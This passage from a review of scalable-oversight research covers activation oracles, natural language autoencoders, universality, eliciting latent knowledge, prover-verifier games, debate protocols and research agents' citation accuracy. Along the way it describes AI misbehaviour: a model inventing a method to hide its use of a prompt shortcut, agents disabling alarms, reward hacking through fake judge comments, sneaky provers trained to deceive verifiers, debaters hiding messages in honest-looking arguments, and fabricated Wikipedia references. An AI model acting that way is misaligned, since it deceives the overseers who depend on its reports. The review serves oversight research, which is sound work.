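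Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and ask questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on those words. Together with other changes, this raised the explainer's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance level.

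Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests underrated the original oracles. On one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle that usually answered "No" was 50% accurate, no better than chance. But its internal score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a sycophantic answer than for an honest one 83% of the time. The way answers were scored can't fully explain the earlier low results, because Jakkli and colleagues had also used a ranking measure and got at most 60% on their own sycophancy test.

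One easy way to reduce invented answers is to ask the oracle ten times and accept an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% overall to 94.3% among accepted answers, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The evaluator would therefore get a correct word in about 18% of all cases, down from 47%. Bauer and colleagues add that in many settings people can get the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

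More training can make an oracle worse at reading activations. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, fine-tuned oracles can become unable to name the concept they were trained on, and they are usually confident when they fail. The base oracle can still identify the concept, so the activations do contain the information.

### Explainers with a traceable summary

An evaluator who gets a surprising answer from an oracle has no simple way to see where it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) addressed this by splitting the explainer in two. An encoder reads the activations and, for each token, selects 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder sees only these concepts and the question. Since the encoder never sees the question, it has to pick concepts useful for many questions. Training uses ordinary web text, with the decoder predicting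 how a short passage continues from the passage's concepts. The decoder then trains on questions about what the model assumes about its users.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prime numbers it had not memorized, such as the 9,950th, and put the answers in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical method. The decoder was much better at revealing the shortcut. But the shortcut was in the prompt that produced the activations, and some of the decoder's answers repeated the prompt's wording, so an evaluator who had read the prompt would have learned little from those answers.

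The decoder did best at this task without the 16-concept limit, the feature that makes its answers traceable. The limited version also began to succeed with more training data, but the concepts' scores for understandability and comprehensiveness started to level off after about 100 million tokens of training.

When the model refused 50 harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description involving legal matters. An evaluator can check these active concepts, which an ordinary oracle does not allow. They do not prove that legal worries caused the refusals, and Huang and colleagues say this would be hard to test directly.

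### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic use a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and the rebuilt version. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average and 1 means they are perfect.

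Researchers used this method to study an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

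The method also helped in an auditing game, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour without access to its training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

The descriptions are much better on general themes than on details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up study by other researchers, examined claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system about the text the model was reading. It found that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details. This is a serious weakness for informed oversight, where the missing fact is often a detail such as a book's title. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them by other means.

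Copying the agent therefore answers part of Christiano's objection, because a copy can learn to read the agent's representations. However, current copies do not read them accurately enough to supply the particular facts an evaluator needs.

### Universality

Under Christiano's standard of universality, the evaluator, with help, should know everything the agent knows. Knowing more than the agent overall is not enough, as the plagiarism example shows.

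*Towards formalizing universality*, in which Christiano defines the idea, turns it into a question of whom an onlooker would trust. Suppose the agent puts the probability that an essay is copied at 99%, and the evaluator puts it at 10%. If an onlooker who hears both figures would side with the agent, the evaluator is missing something. The evaluator meets the standard if the onlooker would adopt the evaluator's estimate whatever they learned about the two sets of beliefs. For any quantity X, this means

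𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ],

where 𝔼 is the onlooker's expectation, 𝔼₁ is the evaluator's, and Φ is any reasonably simple fact about what the evaluator and the agent believe. The agent's beliefs include those that someone could reasonably infer from its behaviour or its workings, so it can't escape the standard by staying silent.

An evaluator that meets this standard gives the agent the right incentive. Suppose the evaluator rewards each action with its estimate of the action's true value, U, and the agent chooses whichever action gets the higher reward. If the agent prefers action 1 to action 2, the evaluator must expect action 1 to have the higher true value. The onlooker trusts the evaluator even after hearing everything the agent believes, so the onlooker also expects action 1 to have the higher true value. In the earlier essay example, such an evaluator would give copies 0 instead of 5,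 so the agent would no longer benefit from copying. The argument applies to actions the evaluator scores. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well in new situations after training ends.

Universality does not require a full understanding of the agent. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and can be useful without containing any knowledge its user lacks. But a system that searches for whatever predicts well may end up with knowledge in a very inconvenient form. Christiano imagines a program that simulates a room atom by atom, including two people in it. The simulation contains a lot of information about the people, but to extract it, the evaluator has to work out how the atoms correspond to them. He hopes that an evaluator could search for this correspondence and test it against known facts.

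The evaluator may use the agent's own computation as a hint, for instance through interpretability tools or by sharing its parameters. Explainers that read activations are early attempts at this. Christiano did not think any of the practical schemes he listed would achieve universality without further ideas.

### What the agent knows and what a human would believe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, sets out its broader research agenda in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Latent knowledge is what a model knows but does not state. The obvious way to extract it is to train a model to answer questions by rewarding correct answers. According to the report, a model trained this way may learn to say what a human would believe instead of what the agent knows.

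An agent that protects a computer could disable the alarms instead of stopping attacks. Suppose researchers use cases labelled by humans to train an explainer to answer "was there an attack?" The explainer could learn to read the answer from the agent's internals, or to predict what a human would conclude from the visible evidence. Both methods give the same answers whenever the humans are right. They differ when the agent has disabled the alarms during an attack, because humans would label that case "no attack".

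Human labeling mistakes can make an explainer that predicts what people believe score better than one that reports the truth. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, the truthful explainer matches 980 labels, while the one that predicts beliefs matches all 1,000. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't remove this advantage.

The explainers that read activations partly avoid the problem, because their training signals do not depend on a human's opinion of each case. Li and colleagues, for example, removed the hint and recorded how the model then answered. But this limits training to questions whose answers researchers already know or can find by experiment.

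Natural language autoencoders need no such answers, but their score measures only how well a text helps to rebuild an activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether a high score requires true descriptions. Anthropic's method starts by training the explainer on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The follow-up study trained an explainer on false statements from Claude instead. After full training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, this system scored 0.68 on reconstruction, nearly matching the ordinary system's 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the ordinary system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during this training.

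One possible reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may provide much of the information the second model needs. Training did remove useless text. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The score seems to discourage text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it still allows false text that does.

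Researchers have also tried training a model on easy cases that humans can judge, hoping it will answer truthfully on harder ones. Other methods use no human labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches, and combinations of them, against three difficulties they expect in realistic use. No technique performed reliably well on all three.

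## Rewarding an explainer for being informative and checkable

Christiano's 2016 post gave no way to compute Info, the explainer's reward. Designers who knew an action's true value could measure how much closer an explanation brings the evaluator's estimate to it, but then they would not need an explainer. A substitute that ignores the truth, such as rewarding any increase in the evaluator's confidence, is easy to compute, but the explainer would then gain as much by convincing the evaluator that a plagiarized essay is original as by exposing the plagiarism.

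Researchers have since published several training signals that could fill this gap. Designers can reward an explainer for writing what a person would write, for convincing a verifier only when the answer is right, or for beating a second explainer in a debate. These signals differ mainly in how much the designers must already know.

### Imitating human explanations

The simplest training signal is a collection of explanations from people. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and treated this as translating the agent's internal representation of its situation into English. Its training text was partly synthetic, whereas *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) used real explanations.

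The researchers asked 60 people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The game paused after every move while the player said aloud why they had made it. The researchers collected more than 2,000 moves with reasons and used them to train a neural network to generate the reason from the move and the state of the board. For example, when the frog moved right, the network might generate the reason that there were cars to the left and in front.

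In the first of two studies, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three explanations of each: the network's, a random one from the human collection, and the best human one. They rated how human each explanation sounded, how well it justified the move, how much it helped them understand the move, and how confident it made them in the frog's ability. The network's explanations scored better than the random ones and worse than the best human ones. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped people tell good moves from bad ones, so the ratings provide very little evidence about Info.

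The explanations also don't give the agent's actual reasons. Ehsan and colleagues state that the explanations "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent". The moves in the rating study came from human players, so there was no AI agent whose reasons the network could have given. This didn't matter to the researchers, who wanted to give non-experts quick and understandable accounts of what a system is doing. But if an agent plagiarized an essay, an explainer trained this way would give the reasons an honest author might have had for writing it.

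The second study suggests that people may prefer explanations that include information the agent didn't use. A simple learning agent can play Frogger well while seeing only a small window around the frog. The researchers trained one explainer on a window of 7 by 7 squares and another on the whole board. Of the 63 people who expressed a preference, 48 said the whole-board explanations made them more confident in the agent. Those explanations can mention a distant truck that an agent with the small window could not see.

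### Convincing a verifier only when the answer is right

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built the truth into the reward. They worked at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. One model, the prover, writes a solution, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether the solution is correct. They call the prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

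- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

These conditions make the verifier's acceptance informative. Suppose half of all answers are wrong. If an explainer convinces the evaluator 90% of the time whether or not the answer is right, a convinced evaluator is correct only 50% of the time. If the explainer instead convinces the evaluator of 90% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones, a convinced evaluator is correct 90% of the time.

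Training alternates between the two models. The researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then train the prover, randomly assigning it a helpful or sneaky role for each problem. They reward it for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it learns to recognize the prover's latest ways of making incorrect solutions convincing.

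Kirchner and colleagues also analyzed this game as a Stackelberg game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers then respond as well as they can. They proved that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the desired properties, completeness and soundness, hold. The proof makes the idealized assumption that provers can produce any solution, and training real networks may not reach the equilibrium.

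For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover without the game, rewarding it only for correct answers. It began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. With the game, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the untrained prover, and more of them were correct.

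But the prover trained in the game solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. The game also trains the sneaky prover to deceive, and contractors became worse at spotting its errors over the rounds as the errors became smaller and more isolated. The contractor result comes from a pilot study whose design flaws the researchers acknowledge. They suggest using the sneaky solutions to train critic models that point out flaws.

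In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for getting a high score from the verifier. They had to stop each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, but human accuracy did not change significantly (again in a flawed pilot). Persuasiveness alone was therefore a poor training signal here, even though the verifier kept learning.

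The verifier's size relative to the prover also matters. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. This makes it uncertain how well any given model can stand in for a human evaluator.

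### A translator for a fixed solver

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that had to convince the verifier. They suggested letting the first model reason freely and training a second one to turn its reasoning into a readable proof.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver to get as many answers right as possible and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's work. The translator is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even when the solver is wrong. Because a faithful translation can be wrong, they change the definition of completeness so that the verifier has to accept the translator's text only when its answer is correct.

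The translator again has two roles. As the faithful translator, τ, it receives the solver's solution s and has to argue convincingly for the solver's answer. As the sneaky translator, τ′, it also receives the correct answer y and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier gives each text a score v between 0 and 1, and its own reward is

R_V = −½ 𝔼[ℓ(v(τ), correct(τ)) + ℓ(v(τ′), correct(τ′))].

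Here correct(τ) is 1 if the text ends with the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and ℓ is a penalty that disappears only when the verifier's score equals that number. The translator's reward is

R_T = ½ 𝔼[r(v(τ), faithful(τ)) + r(v(τ′), 1 − correct(τ′))].

The function r gives any text that fulfils its role a higher reward than any text that doesn't. Among texts that fulfil their role, those with a higher verifier score get a higher reward. Kim and Lee prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and both completeness and soundness hold.

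When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to repeat the wrong answer, and R_T rewards it for making that answer convincing, which is the sneaky translator's job. Kim and Lee therefore change the sign of the reward in actual training. The translator writes four versions of each text, and v′ is a version's verifier score relative to the other three, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

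| What the text does | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer that breaks its role | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fulfils its role, but v′ is 0 or less | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fulfils its role, and v′ is above 0 | v′ | −v′ | v′ |

For the faithful translator, the last row is (2c − 1)v′ in the paper's notation, where c is 1 if the solver is right and 0 if it is wrong.

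Suppose four faithful versions have v′ scores of 1.5, 0.3, −0.7 and −1.1. If the solver is right, their rewards are 1.5, 0.3, −2 and −2, so training favours the most convincing version. If the solver is wrong, the sign change makes their rewards −1.5, −0.3, −2 and −2. Training then favours the version just above average, but the two least convincing versions still get the lowest reward. With four versions, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7, so an above-average version always gets more than the −2 given to a below-average one. The sign change removes the reward for making a wrong answer as convincing as possible, but it does not teach the translator to make wrong answers look wrong.

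Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older and fairly weak model, as solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. Training raised the solver's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%. The translator scored 56.9%, so the legibility tax almost vanished, and its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in their version of the ordinary game scored only 22.3%.

The 99.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require it to end with that answer. The figure also doesn't measure whether the translator kept the solver's reasoning. The comparison with the ordinary game is flawed too, because Kim and Lee's prover had to write its proof without first working through the problem, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. Their version of the game also differed from the original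 in its models, prompts and training algorithm.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the texts became shorter and more structured, and give an example. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver correctly calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before the game, the faithful translator explained this at length, including the addition. After eight rounds, it gave only yesterday's 42 books, today's 126, and "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126. The faithful translator had left out the addition, the one step that shows why 168 is right and 126 is wrong. This is only one example, but it shows that a text can suit a small verifier and still omit what a human would want to check.

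Both versions of the game also depend on known correct answers, which supply the verifier's training labels and determine whether a sneaky text has succeeded. Kim and Lee's sign change uses them too. Nobody has such answers for the actions that make informed oversight difficult. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on many kinds of problems with known answers will stay checkable on problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

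### Rewarding a second explainer for rebutting the first

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a training method that does not require its designers to know the correct answer. Two models argue for different answers, a judge picks one, and the winner earns the reward. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the method assumes, the best way to win is to argue for the truth.

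*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. An agent submits a large software change, and a second model, the critic, claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The agent defends the function by going through it step by step. The critic then disputes a single step, which calls a library function. The agent cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the whole change.

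*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether debate helps human judges answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single advocate, called a consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with stronger AI debaters.

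| Study | Who argued | Judges' accuracy after a debate | After a single advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly experienced debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues' judges were right only 60% of the time without any help.

Michael and colleagues also measured something close to Info. They compared the probability a judge gave to the right answer at the start and at the end, and expressed the change in bits, so going from 50% to 100% counts as one bit. Debates between people gave the judge 0.09 bits per round, while the other three arrangements gave 0.01 or less. The researchers needed to know the right answers to calculate this, but not to score the debaters, because each debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to the answer that debater was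 defending.

The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent is useful. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a single advocate, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of someone arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had failed to use evidence in the story well, and more skilled debaters should be able to reduce this problem.

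Khan and colleagues found support for this by making their models more persuasive. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but more persuasive models arguing without an opponent made the judges less accurate. An explainer trained only to persuade may therefore be dangerous by itself but useful when it faces an equally capable opponent.

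More recent work gives further reason to distrust a lone advocate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in experiments that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if the listener started with little confidence. False claims were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Evaluators who need an explainer usually start with little confidence.

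However, these comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of debate, because designers would not normally make an explainer defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its single advocate does not have to defend a false answer, and the critic in its debate acts more like a verifier than an opposing advocate.

Debate has also helped people judge other subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but changed little after hearing a single advocate, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However,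 the debate group had started ten points lower. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, which is a problem for any plan to replace people with them during training.

Two models may help a judge more by working together to resolve their disagreements than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI judges were more accurate with the collaborative method in 10 of 12 conditions.

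Some evidence suggests that debate works as a training reward, not only as an aid to judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained only on an AI judge's scores earned increasing reward while its answers became less accurate. It learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments made to look like the judge's own. With a critic in the training, reward hacking decreased and accuracy stayed at its peak.

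The human studies of reading comprehension are limited because the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they could see the story. Khan and colleagues point out that future models may also reason better than their judges, and that the studies' results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story to fit the wrong answer.

### Arguments too tangled to check

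An explainer with superior reasoning can make a wrong argument whose mistake is hard to find, and quotations cannot solve this problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

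They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians could show was not prime without knowing its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, then picks a number X and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but would have to find the factors to say which. The honest debater can prove their answer with a standard test for prime numbers. But the dishonest debater can then reply that the proof that the test works must contain a mistake, while claiming not to know where it is.

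A judge might see through this case, because factoring large numbers is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano could not find any such giveaway in the physics debates. There, the dishonest debater repeatedly picked a plausible subclaim that would support the wrong answer and had about a 50% chance of being false. After enough of these steps, several of the argument's assumptions were false, and neither side knew which.

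If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks 20 random steps has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as in an honest argument. Asking for more certainty would also hurt honest debaters. Less than half of one honest physics argument took about 30 claims. If the claims are independent and each is 99% certain, the chance that all 30 are true is only 74%.

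Rewarding an explainer for being checkable limits what it can pass on. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert may be justifiably confident because of long experience, but unable to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Similarly, a model may have learned in training to recognize that an action is bad, but lose a debate about whether it is.

### Rewarding good estimates instead of found mistakes

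Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this situation. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover, rather than the critic, now has to find a mistake. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each half of the dishonest claim a probability of 50%. A prover without the factors cannot show that either probability is wrong, so the claim fails.

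The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If a true claim has only unstable arguments to support it, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because the judge cannot tell an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one. An evaluator who followed this rule would reject some good actions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the researchers have since corrected the error.

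Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, an agent defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers on the subject support it. If the agent says two thirds do when at most half do, it has misdescribed at least one sixth of the papers. A critic who checks a random paper from the claimed two thirds has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding a misdescribed one. After ten such checks, the chance is at least 94%.

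If the agent says that 50 of 99 papers support its claim, the result changes if even one of them doesn't, so the critic might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the agent loses if the objection is justified. The agent therefore has to find an argument with some margin for error.

In the new kind of game, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does. The new game's guarantee also holds for every individual question, while the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li, Xun and colleagues expect the new game to be easier to train on in practice.

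Long arguments still take many debates to check. If each claim rests on 99 papers, each paper's claims rest on 99 others, and so on for three levels, the critic's chance of reaching a false claim in one debate may be only one in 64 (a quarter at each level). Raising that chance to 99% takes about 300 debates, still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. These mathematical results are about idealized debaters and do not show whether language models trained under either protocol would behave this way.

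Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if a debate always ends with the right verdict, a debater usually has many ways to win honestly and can choose among them to serve another goal. It can decide which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to affect the outcome, and these shifts carry information about something unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow with every round. The debater is like the agent that hides messages in cat pictures, except that it hides them in its explanation. Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by having the cross-examiner look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, but this gives the verifier more work and limits only the strategy they studied.

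## Explanations that point to source material

A quotation, a title or a link is about the simplest explanation an explainer can give. With one, an evaluator who suspects plagiarism can compare two texts instead of searching a library. In the debates about science fiction stories, judges could rely on the quotations because software had marked them as genuine.

In the controlled part of their plagiarism study, Gupta and Pruthi measured how much this helps. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new research proposals, then tested how often two models detected the plagiarism.

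| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Gupta and Pruthi conclude that finding the source is the main difficulty, rather than recognizing the similarity. GPT-4o scored higher from memory, probably because it wrote the disguised versions. Every proposal in this test was plagiarized, so the results don't show how often the models would label an original one as plagiarized.

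Comparing two texts can still take expertise. One AI-written proposal renamed a published paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", and expert reviewers in an earlier study missed the match. But once someone names the source, others can check the accusation. In four cases, the original papers' authors lowered an expert's similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale.

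### The first systems trained to quote sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links, scroll, or quote a passage from the current page. If the quoted passage appeared on the page, the software saved it with the page's title and domain name. When the model finished browsing, it wrote its answer from the saved passages.

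The researchers first trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person saw two answers to the same question with their references and decided which was better. People judged the answers on factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, but training used only the overall verdict.

About 16,000 of these comparisons went into training a reward model, which gives a number to an answer and its references. The difference d between two answers' numbers predicts how often people will prefer the first one:

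P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, about 73% of people should prefer it. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

The references were meant to help the people whose judgements trained the model. Nakano and colleagues explain that without them, these people would have had to do difficult and subjective research of their own. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true, and people agree more often about whether the passage supports it.

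*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. It sends the question to Google Search, reads the results, and writes an answer followed by one quotation. The software can restrict the quotation to text that occurs word for word in the source, which prevents the model from inventing quotations.

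People rated whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose which of two answers they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the human raters, it received the quotation but not the rest of the document.

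The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of questions in a factual set and 67% in a set asking for explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where its reward model's score was lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

### Supported claims can still be false

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

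Menick and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a quotation showing that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, because hardly anyone writes a page explaining this. Similarly, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, the model would need a list of every president's occupation. An agent that claims its essay is original would also struggle to find a quotation that supports the claim.

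A quotation can also be genuine and relevant but still misleading. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages a model to select references people will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. In both systems, the agent chose the evidence for its own answer, and a single reward covered both the answer and the evidence. Both groups suggest debate as a remedy.

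An agent that can change web pages could create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues imagine a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reference that looks reliable, and they expect that training would reinforce this if the model ever happened to do it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links.

### How accurately research agents cite

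Research agents now read large numbers of web pages and write long reports with citations. Studies of these reports disagree widely about how often the cited pages support the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of 100 PhD-level research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) found accuracies of 40% to 80% in *DeepTRACE*.

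*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software matched each sentence with its citation and tried to open the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
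| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An evaluator who only glances at a linked page will therefore usually find nothing wrong. They have to look for the particular fact, and with some models they will fail to find it more than half the time.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

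Some of the failures may come from how they were measured. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the model may have been citing the source for only some of them. The judge also counted a fact as unsupported when it was uncertain.

Studies also differ in what they count. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured both citation precision, which concerns whether a report's citations support its claims, and citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that have one supporting them. On 50 questions, Nvidia's AI-Q system had a precision of 87.6% but a recall of 64.5%, so its citations were mostly good, but more than a third of the claims that needed one lacked adequate support.

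The main test used 20 questions and covered three leading open-source systems, in which several AI agents search, take notes and write the report. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the best ones the other two use, often invented statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

Hirsch and colleagues traced each error to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. But the notes that another agent wrote by combining several documents were the least reliable material, with mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. Only 3.8% of the passages copied from a single document had a mistake.

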